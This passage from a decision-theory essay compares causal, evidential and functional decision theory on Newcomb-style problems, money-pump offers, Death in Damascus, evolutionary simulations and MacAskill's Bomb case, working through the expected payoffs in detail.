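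That works for an assistant with a gun, but less well for a person who resolves to pay the driver, remembers why, and pays without compulsion. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute in this way. Some appeal to the rationality of not reopening a settled question. Others start by evaluating procedures for deliberating, and hold that it is rational to act on a beneficial one even when it sometimes goes against one's present preferences. A causal decision theorist who accepted either kind of argument could allow an agent to keep its commitments without being an automaton.

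The July 2026 blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests describing the consideration behind FDT's advice as something like cooperating with one's past self, and separating it from decision theory proper. This description fits the resolute hitchhiker well. It is less clear how it would apply to someone who encounters transparent boxes and whose past self had never heard of them.

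Joyce defends separating acts from dispositions in an imagined exchange that Arbital quotes. Irene turned down the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel took it and is not. Rachel admits she would like to be the type of person who refuses, but says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Since she can't change her type now, she has no reason to leave the $1,000.

Arbital replies that Rachel's type is the outcome of her reasoning, which is still going on, so if she can control her act, she can also control the type of decision she makes. But the causal decision theorist uses "control" to mean causing something, and Rachel's present reasoning does not cause last Friday's prediction. The self-endorsement argument persuades those who already think that a theory of rational choice should cover what sort of agent to be. It does not by itself refute someone who thinks that this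 is a separate question.

### Whether functional decision theory endorses itself

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is stable under self-assessment in fair problems, roughly those whose payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do. They consider an FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter and could switch to CDT just long enough to pay. The agent doesn't want to switch, because it reasons that if its decision procedure allowed this, blackmailers would target it more often.

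The example with two predictors gives the same result in figures. Suppose an FDT agent can change its theory at noon. If its procedure outputs "stay the same", both predictors probably fill their boxes, and the expected total is $1,980,000. If it outputs "become Son-of-CDT", the morning predictor probably foresees the change and leaves her box empty, and the expected total is $1,001,000. The FDT agent therefore prefers to keep FDT by $979,000, whereas a CDT agent given the same choice prefers Son-of-CDT by $1,000.

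Whether an FDT agent has reason to change its decision theory depends on the predictor. If the morning predictor bases her forecast on something independent of the agent's decision procedure, an FDT agent already takes both of her boxes, so it needs no exception and again has no reason to change. But if a mind reader will pay $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT at midnight, an FDT agent should follow CDT at midnight. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, though they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. They also do not prove that FDT is stable in all fair problems.

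These comparisons judge each theory by its own standards. When CDT recommends its own replacement, its followers have to explain why, because the criticism uses only their own assumptions. FDT's recommendation of itself provides no comparable support for it, as the alphabetical theory shows, but does remove one objection that FDT might have faced.

### Changing preferences instead of the theory

Schwarz accepts that it is worth asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent meant to get the most utility over its lifetime. But the engineer can also change what the agent wants. She could build the proud blackmail victim, who would rather face ruin than submit, or an agent that cares about others. In Schwarz's version of the twin dilemma, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten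 years.

A prisoner who minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own will want to minimize their total. If the twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so CDT recommends it. Much less concern is enough in Lewis's version, where cooperating costs $1,000 and gives the partner $1,000,000. There, a CDT agent cooperates if it values a dollar for its partner more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

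Schwarz thinks evolution may have made people cooperative in this way, and cites work by Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn that develops the idea. A CDT agent that cared about others would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. When the commenter on his later post argued that similar situations are common, he answered that this may be true of agents who want only money or pleasure, but that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing.

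A selfish CDT agent could make such a change to itself. If it can acquire a dislike of taking box A that outweighs $1,000 before the predictor scans it, the new preference is worth $979,000 by the agent's present standards. The preference works as a binding commitment, with the advantage that the agent will not later want to undo it. Even if the agent could dismiss the armed assistant, it would have no reason to, because it would not want to take box A.

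Like the blackmail victim's pride, though, this dislike is less flexible than FDT. The agent would leave the $1,000 behind even when the predictor had scanned it too early or looked only at its age and education. FDT takes both boxes in the second case. The engineer could instead give the agent a dislike that it felt only when a predictor had modelled its decision procedure accurately enough for one-boxing to earn more. A CDT agent with that preference would choose as an FDT agent does in Newcomb's problem, but the engineer would have had to use FDT to work out what the agent should want.

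## Bets that a causal decision theorist accepts and loses

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent earns less than a one-boxer but still gains money, and its defenders can say that it got as much as it could from the boxes in front of it. This defense doesn't work when the agent could have declined for free but instead paid for something it should expect to lose money on, given its own beliefs about the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed such an offer in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, then extended it so that the loss is certain.

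### Two boxes for a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take, so both boxes contain $3 if she expected him to buy nothing. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomize his choice in a way that she can't foresee.

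The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the predictor was wrong about him, which has a probability of 0.25. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for the $1 he pays, a loss of $0.25.

A CDT buyer calculates differently, because his choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. Then

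P(box 1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box therefore has at least a ½ probability of being full. By the causal calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, which is $0.50 more than its price. This is true whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, so he always buys.

Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller about what the boxes are worth. If he took box 1, he now values it at $0.75 and the box he left behind at $2.25 or more. He could have foreseen before he bought that he would regret his choice.

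An FDT agent compares three outputs of its decision procedure. Buying either box is worth −$0.25 and buying nothing is worth $0, so it declines both boxes, as does an EDT agent.

The seller does not need to be very accurate. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by offering any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, a CDT buyer values one of the boxes at at least $1.05, but gets only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average.

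Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who gives money away, this seller makes a profit, so people would have a reason to make such offers if CDT agents were common. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think the offer avoids the complaint that the predictor simply rewards a rival theory. Rewarding other people does not get an agent to hand over money it was free to keep.

### Paying to avoid the offer

A causal decision theorist may not mind an expected loss, since the dispute is partly about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer for a fee of $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

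On Monday, a CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he pays a $0.20 fee to prevent it. He treats the purchase as an event to forecast like any other and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the fee. This guarantees him a loss of $0.20, although he could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees the bettor a loss. The term usually implies that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet this condition by having a third person make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller never learns what is inside.

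If there is a mistake, it is Tuesday's purchase. Anyone who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would have reason to pay on Monday, even if they followed EDT until then.

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent favors one-boxing before the predictor scans it and changes its mind because of the scan. Here the prediction was made on Sunday, so nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's assessment changes only because the choice it expected to make later is now the one it is making.

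One repair is to have the agent follow the policy that CDT would have chosen at the start. Declining both offers is $0.20 better than paying the fee, so this agent never pays it. But the prediction was already settled on Monday, so the agent still prefers buying a box to buying nothing, and it still loses $0.25 on average. The repair also makes the agent's choices depend on irrelevant details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If "the start" means the agent's first decision, the agent one-boxes, but it would two-box if it had not faced the peppermint decision.

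### Death in Damascus

The two-box offer has the same structure as an older problem Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city it lists.

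Each city looks worse to the man the more confident he is that he will go there. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, derives that if survival is worth 10 and the predictions are almost perfect, the causal expected value of going to a city is about 10 × (1 − the probability of going there). Newcomb's problem doesn't have this instability, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing however confident the agent is of choosing it.

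*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds dollar values to the problem: survival is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and staying in Damascus is free. Death predicts the agent's choice perfectly. A causal decision theorist who is 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. If the agent then becomes sure of fleeing, staying looks better. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who is certain of performing it, and here neither act is.

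Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce answer with a model of deliberation due to Skyrms. The agent notices that fleeing looks better, becomes somewhat more confident that it will flee, recalculates, and continues in this way until the two acts look equally good. If s is its probability of staying, this happens when

(1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000 − $1

so s = 0.5005. The agent ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay and 49.95% confident that it will flee. Joyce then permits either act, while Arntzenius holds that CDT tells the agent what to believe but not which act to choose. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, reaches a similar result without adding anything to CDT. He argues that a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs the agent has when it chooses, and that at this point it simply has a tie to break. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed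 Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's version miscalculates expected utilities in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

At the equilibrium, the CDT agent values both acts at $499.50, but it dies whichever it chooses. If it flees 49.95% of the time, fleeing also costs it an average of $0.4995. An FDT agent stays and dies too, but keeps its dollar.

A CDT agent could save the money by always breaking the tie in favour of staying. The earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that a rational agent's beliefs about its own acts should match how often it performs them. An agent that always stayed would therefore be certain of staying, and fleeing would then look better again.

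### The unpredictable coin

A 50-cent loss is small compared with dying. In 2014 Arif Ahmed devised a version in which the agent can improve its chances of survival. Fleeing is free in this version, and a merchant offers to sell the agent a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin, but not how it will land. An agent that chooses a city without the coin always dies, while one that buys the coin and flips it to choose survives half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

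A CDT agent will nevertheless not pay even one cent for the coin, while FDT and EDT agents would pay up to $500. Death is in one of the two cities, so the causal values of going to each add up to $1,000, and at least one of them is $500 or more. The coin sends the agent to each city half the time, so buying it is worth $500 minus its price, which is less than the higher of those two values.

The online article *Death in Damascus* describes another trade, in which the agent can buy a $1 ticket while choosing a city. The ticket pays $11 if the agent survives. A CDT agent that does not revise its beliefs while deciding values the ticket at $5.50 or more, so it buys. After choosing a city, it thinks the ticket is worthless and sells it back for a cent, losing $0.99. This trade is less reliable than the one with the Monday fee because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note about similar schemes, a buyer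 who foresees undoing a purchase may not make it.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also adds a third destination. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there first has a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, going to either city causes a better outcome than climbing Olympus, so no version of CDT that respects causal dominance recommends the climb. A CDT agent dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. FDT and EDT agents die on Olympus and get $500.

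### Staying undecided

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the calculation that leads the buyer to take a box, because it uses the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks that the chosen option must have the highest expected value at the time of choice. Once the buyer settles on box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he settles on buying nothing, both boxes look full. He should therefore remain undecided between the boxes and let something other than deliberation break the tie. If the seller cannot predict which box he will take, the buyer gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. He then has no reason to pay Monday's fee, and he does better than an EDT agent.

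This works only if the seller cannot predict him, but the original offer assumes that she predicts with 75% accuracy. If she can foresee how he will break the tie, deliberating to the kind of equilibrium that Arntzenius and Joyce describe does not protect him. In that equilibrium, he thinks each box is as likely to be full as empty, so he still expects to gain $0.50 by taking either one. He takes one and loses $0.25 on average.

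Schwarz's version of CDT avoids this result because it requires the state of indecision to be stable too. When the seller can foresee the tie-break, Schwarz finds no stable choice and no stable indecision. He thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also understand the view that rationality doesn't settle what to do.

Another of his posts, *Dicing with death*, applies the same approach to Ahmed's coin. With survival worth $1,000 and the coin priced at $1, the average payoffs are:

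| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The CDT agent does better in the first two rows because it relies on an unpredictable tie-break. An EDT or FDT agent that could choose to remain undecided would do so and also average $500. The third row is Ahmed's case, where Schwarz again finds no stable option. Indecision means certain death, but an agent that is sure it will buy the coin could save $1 by going straight to one of the cities. Schwarz suggests that a further rule might rank the unstable options, and buying the coin ranks best on the measure he proposes. That rule would match FDT's advice, but only by recommending an option with lower causal expected value than another.

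Schwarz grants elsewhere that CDT needs to say something about problems with no equilibrium, because he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. In his example, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who remains undecided. An agent who goes straight to either city has a 40% chance of survival and one who remains undecided has none, yet neither city is ratifiable.

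He is more puzzled by a case from Dmitri Gallow in which the losing choice is stable. An agent takes box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the one before. The next box is therefore probably worth $100 more than the agent's first box, whether the agent keeps its box ($100 against $0) or swaps ($0 against −$100). Swapping looks better by $100 − $60 = $40, so a CDT agent swaps, and it always loses $60 if the predictor is infallible. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even, and so does an FDT agent if the prediction depends on its decision procedure.

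Schwarz replies that the predictor has put CDT agents in a worse position, as in Newcomb's problem. This is a reasonable defence of the swap, because a CDT agent that kept its box would probably lose $100. The reply does not help with the two-box offer, where the buyer can keep his dollar.

### Denying the prediction or changing the theory

A causal decision theorist can instead deny that anyone could be so predictable. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT against Ahmed's case by challenging the "uncanny correlation" between Death's predictions and the agent's choices. This objection is much weaker against the two-box offer, which requires only slightly better than even accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic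 program can predict it perfectly, so a defender of CDT would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

Letting the buyer toss a coin to choose a box does not solve the problem either. CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the better-looking box, and a seller who can see whether the buyer tosses it can empty both boxes if he does. He would then lose about $1 by tossing, so he buys without tossing and still loses $0.25 on average. Armendt, who defends CDT, also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

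Other replies change how the buyer handles uncertainty. For example, he could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution least favourable to it. Box 1 is probably empty on one distribution and box 2 on another, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this repair as worth considering. It prevents the loss, but the buyer no longer maximizes ordinary expected value.

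Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, uses risk aversion to explain similar cases, but concedes that it cannot be the whole explanation. A cautious buyer might well refuse to pay $1 for an even chance of $3. But if the seller is 99% accurate, she can offer a $90 prize and still make an average of $0.10 per sale. The buyer then believes he would be paying $1 for at least an even chance of $90, which only an extremely cautious buyer would refuse.

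Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The counterexample is strong if the agent is predictable and values its options by ordinary causal expected value. It does not refute two-boxing, because a buyer who judges each option by its least favourable distribution two-boxes and also declines the offer.

### Why the bets do not favour FDT over EDT

EDT and FDT agents get the same payoffs in the two-box offer, Ahmed's coin problem and the Olympus case. Yudkowsky and Soares say an advantage of FDT is that it needs no ratification procedure, but EDT needs none in these cases either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that EDT gives the right answers for the wrong reason, because it treats the link between choice and prediction as just another correlation. The evidence for this criticism is XOR blackmail, where EDT agents pay $1,000 because paying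 is good news.

FDT may even be more exposed to such offers than EDT. Suppose the seller predicts from a gene that inclines people towards one box or the other, she is right 75% of the time about FDT agents too, and the agents cannot detect their own inclination before they choose. An FDT agent treats the gene, like the smoking lesion, as something its decision procedure does not influence. It therefore values at least one box at $1.50 or more, buys it and loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent that knows the seller's accuracy buys neither box.

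## Simulated populations and comparisons over sets of problems

FDT earns more than CDT in some problems and the same in others, so its overall advantage depends on which problems and opponents an agent meets. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020), agents with different decision theories played against one another and multiplied according to their earnings. FDT agents came to dominate most of these populations. In the prisoner's dilemma, they dominated because they could recognize each other fairly reliably, and much simpler rules could have used that ability equally well.

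### A population playing the prisoner's dilemma

In Topper's first game, two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of defectors, who always defect, as CDT agents would; cooperators, who always cooperate; and FDT agents, who calculate what to do.

Before choosing, each player receives a signal of its partner's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types at random. Only FDT agents use the signal, combining it with each type's share of the population to calculate how likely the partner is to be another FDT agent. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice.

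In the first generation, an FDT agent whose signal reads "FDT" is 90% sure that its partner is also an FDT agent. It calculates an expected payoff of 6.16 for cooperating and 4.30 for defecting, so it cooperates. It defects after either of the other signals, because its partner's choice probably doesn't depend on its own. These choices give the following average payoffs.

| Type | Against defectors | Against cooperators | Against FDT agents | Overall |
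|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector (CDT) | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |

FDT agents earn slightly less than defectors against the first two types, because they sometimes mistake these opponents for FDT agents and cooperate. They do better than defectors only when they meet other FDT agents.

Each generation plays 100 rounds with random partners. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favoring high earners, and removes 1%, favoring low earners. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random. FDT agents came to dominate within 750 generations. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs and in a run that began with a large CDT majority.

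Topper found that FDT agents never cooperated when the signal was 60% accurate or less, and so spread no faster than defectors, but at about 65% they eventually took over. This is because an FDT agent gains 3 by cooperating if its partner makes the same choice for the same reason, and loses 3 otherwise. The partner does so only if it is an FDT agent (probability q, given the signal) and has itself received the signal "FDT" (probability p, the signal's accuracy), so cooperating is better when pq is above ½. With three equal groups, q equals p, so the signal must be at least 71% accurate. Once the cooperators have died out and FDT agents make up half the population, 64% is enough.

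Topper reports that in the run with the CDT majority, FDT agents began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. By the same condition, with a 90% signal and these payoffs, they should have begun when they were about 6.5% of the population. Either that run used a weaker signal or the program differs from its description.

### How much the signal builds in

An agent with no theory of choice would have earned the same 6.8 in the first generation if it carried the FDT label, cooperated whenever the signal read "FDT" and otherwise defected. Biologists call this kind of cooperation a green-beard effect, after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. EDT agents with their own label could also have cooperated with each other, but Topper left EDT out because of its "problems and unpopularity". The simulation shows that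 cooperating with recognized partners raises payoffs, which is a reason to prefer FDT to CDT but not to EDT or the label-matching rule.

CDT agents receive the same signal, so Topper did not give FDT agents private information. But a CDT agent has no use for the signal, since it expects to gain 3 by defecting against any partner. The signal favors FDT because it identifies the one group of partners whose choices depend on the agent's own, and because no other type of agent can imitate the signal.

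A defector that was mistaken for an FDT agent 90% of the time would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against FDT agents, who earn 6.7 against each other. In a population of FDT agents and such mimics, the mimics would spread until they made up about 44%. At that point the signal would no longer justify cooperation and everyone would earn 4. The program never generates a mimic, though Topper concludes that FDT is "invulnerable to invasion".

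Topper also claims that FDT can do better than CDT in this game but never worse. This claim depends on the agents choosing after they see the signal. Suppose half the population are FDT agents, half are defectors, and the signal is 55% accurate. Topper's FDT agents would defect and everyone would get 4. Agents that chose a policy beforehand, as UDT recommends, would also consider the cases where a partner recognizes them but they don't recognize the partner, in which they get 10. They would cooperate on the signal "FDT" and average 4.49. But defectors would average 4.68, because FDT agents would often cooperate with them by mistake. Since natural selection depends on relative payoffs, the policy with the higher ex ante value would become less common.

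### Cooperation among agents with no theory

Cooperation can spread even among individuals who cannot recognize each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in the 1990s that cooperators only need to meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example because offspring stay near their parents.

Suppose that in Topper's game each agent meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. When each meets its own type, a cooperator gets 3 more than a defector (7 − 4). When each meets a random partner, a cooperator gets 3 less on average. Cooperators therefore earn more overall when 3r > 3(1 − r), which means r > ½. This is true however rare cooperators are, and it also applies to organisms that don't reason, such as bacteria. CDT agents in such a population would defect, mostly meet each other, and die out.

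Skyrms noted that the average payoff here has the same form as EDT's expected value, because the probability of meeting a cooperator depends on one's own strategy. Evolution produces agents who cooperate, whatever their reasons, and these agents need not reason as EDT recommends.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that do reason. It defines an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b. If everyone cooperates in Topper's game, a player who switches to defecting expects 4b + 10(1 − b). When b is above ½, this is less than the 7 it gets by cooperating. Selection with correlated pairing has the same threshold.

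They also told each of nine large language models how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they completed the switch between 60% and 80%. One model, GPT 5.4 mini, defected at every level. The experiment measured how often models cooperated, not what they earned, and some of the cooperation might have lowered their payoffs. Two models responded even to similarity scores that were pure noise, and an agent that does this will cooperate with partners who defect.

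### Predictors and a guessing game

Topper's second simulation uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents average 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, and CDT agents average 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. Because FDT agents earned about nine times as much, they took over quickly, within 200 generations even when every agent began with CDT and FDT appeared only through mutation.

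The program adds up earnings over 100 rounds, so it measures the ex ante score. Topper hoped it would settle "empirically" whether to leave the visible 1,000 behind. But critics such as Schwarz already accept that agents who leave it behind can be richer on average, so a simulation of average earnings cannot answer their objection.

The result is also about an act more than a theory. Sjölander assumes that two theories that always recommend the same act are equally easy to predict, so they have the same average payoff. A theory that tells agents to choose at random cannot beat the better pure choice in a Newcomb simulation by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent chooses a probability of one-boxing, and a predictor reads that probability with some accuracy. The average reward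 is linear in this probability, so one of the two pure choices is always at least as good as any mixture. With prizes of $10 and $1, one-boxing was best above 55% accuracy, as the formula predicts. Aryal and colleagues describe what a CDT agent would do but did not simulate one.

Topper's third game asks players to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses, each between 0 and 100. A third of the players guess at random, a third use CDT and a third use FDT. FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will guess the same number as they do. CDT agents ignore the other CDT agents and forecast the average from the other two groups. In the first round, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, since both groups guess 0 once the random players are gone.

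This victory is weak evidence about CDT, because CDT does not require an agent to ignore a third of the population. In a group of 10,000, one player's guess barely affects the average, so a CDT agent only has to forecast what the others will guess. If CDT and FDT agents all forecast correctly, they all guess 20. The average is then (50 + 20 + 20)/3 = 30, two-thirds of which is 20, and the theories tie. Topper admits that the behavior of the simulated CDT agents is "perhaps rather shallow".

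### Dominance over a class of problems

One can also compare theories over a set of problems without simulating a population. Daniel Hintze's thesis *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (Arizona State University, 2014) counts one theory as dominating another if it does well on every problem where the other does well and on some where the other does badly. Doing well means having the higher expected payoff before the problem begins. Hintze argued that timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT.

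Supporters of TDT had similar ambitions for it. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. Altair (2023) concluded in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* that TDT "consistently wins" on the problems he examined.

According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, TDT suits problems where the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to what it observes. UDT also covers problems where the payoff depends on how the agent would have responded to a different observation. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, an agent that finds box B empty has lost the million because the predictor expected it to take both boxes if it saw box B full.

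Hintze's test can be applied to cases with known payoffs. In the table below, "yes" means that neither of the other two theories has a higher ex ante payoff.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | no | yes | yes |
| Transparent boxes, 99% accuracy | no | no | yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | no | no | yes |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | no | no | yes |
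| XOR blackmail | yes | no | yes |
| Smoking lesion | yes | no | yes |
| Two boxes for a dollar each, seller predicts from a gene | no | yes | no |
| Newcomb's Revenge | yes | no | no |

FDT dominates both EDT and CDT over the first six problems. Adding the gene-reading seller ends its dominance over EDT, and adding Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon rewards people who would two-box in the original problem, ends its dominance over CDT. A claim of dominance therefore depends on how good the reasons are for excluding such problems.

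### How the mix of problems changes the average

An average can include both problems where FDT wins and problems where CDT wins, but calculating it requires knowing how common each kind is. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times with the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000. In a share s of the games, the predictor is 99% accurate. In the others, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B. An FDT agent that can tell which kind of predictor it faces one-boxes only with the accurate kind.

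| Share with accurate predictors | CDT | FDT, if it can tell them apart | One-boxing every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $501,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,510 | $501,489 | $500,490 |
| 1% | $496,100 | $505,890 | $504,900 |
| 10% | $452,000 | $549,900 | $549,000 |
| 100% | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |

If FDT can tell accurate predictors from the others, its average lead over CDT is s × $979,000, where s is the share of games with an accurate predictor. Even if each decision cost FDT an extra dollar, it would still earn more on average than CDT provided that more than one game in 979,000 had an accurate predictor. If FDT cannot tell the predictors apart, it should one-box every time when more than one in 980 is accurate, and otherwise take both boxes as CDT does.

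Topper varied the stakes in six further runs, drawing both prizes at random between 1 and 1,000,000 and the predictor's accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of them. If the two prizes are independent draws and the larger goes in box B, FDT has the higher expected payoff in about 61% of cases, and the theories tie in the rest. That figure depends on the choice of problems, since none of the random cases could favor CDT.

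Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, this one without predictors, shows that the mix of worlds can reverse which agent does better. An agent repeatedly chose between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually had the higher payoff sometimes lost 1,000. A cautious agent judged each option by how it would do in the worse of the two kinds of world, while its rival assumed that only 1% of worlds were risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6 and its rival's was 609.6. When 1% were risky, the cautious agent's was 39.6 and its rival's was 0.4.

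Nobody has measured how often people face accurate predictors. Topper thinks they often do, because poker players read each other's faces and people who seem trustworthy get treated better. But such encounters don't add to FDT's average lead if later consequences of the choice, such as a damaged reputation, would lead a CDT agent to act the same way.

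## Cases built to show functional decision theory doing worse

Critics of FDT have built cases in which its advice looks disastrous. In Bomb, the best known, an FDT agent knowingly burns to death to avoid paying $100. The agent's policy still has the higher ex ante score, so the dispute is over whether someone who can see the bomb should act on that score. In Procreation, a CDT agent does better than an FDT agent by both scores, but people disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

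### Bomb

MacAskill set out the case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box it would take, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

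Suppose that she predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. If V is what the agent's life is worth to it in dollars and e is her error rate, the average losses are

Policy of taking Left: eV

Policy of taking Right: (1 − e) × $100

When the predictor errs, an agent with the second policy finds Left empty, takes it and pays nothing. At the predictor's stated error rate, taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs an average of $10⁻¹⁷. People accept a far greater risk of death when they drive to a cheaper shop to save $100.

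These formulas assume a blackmailer who errs in both directions and demands $100. As with blackmail, FDT's advice depends on the error rate.

| Predictor's error rate | Value of life above which FDT takes Right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about $10 million |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | $10²⁶ |

An agent who sees the bomb dies if it takes Left and pays $100 if it takes Right. If its life is worth $10 million, Right is better by $9,999,900. CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. Out of a trillion trillion agents who follow FDT's advice, about one burns to death and the others save $100 each.

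### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb knows where the bomb is and what it will do, yet FDT recommends taking Left.

One could object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of its evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

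The principle also rules out several choices that many people approve of. Commenters on the *Critique* pointed out that Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city, knows that he is safe and that paying the driver will cost him $1,000. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, he should keep the money. Anyone who thinks he should pay, even apart from gratitude or honesty, must reject the principle. MacAskill can accept this result because he judges acts and dispositions separately.

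A commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave another example. A good predictor offers to bet $2 against a player's $1 on a fair coin. A player who loses can refuse to pay, but the predictor pays winners only if she expects they would have paid after losing. If she predicts perfectly, players who would pay average 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and players who would refuse average $0. After a loss, Guaranteed Payoffs recommends refusing to pay. Most people would probably pay, though perhaps because they had agreed to the bet.

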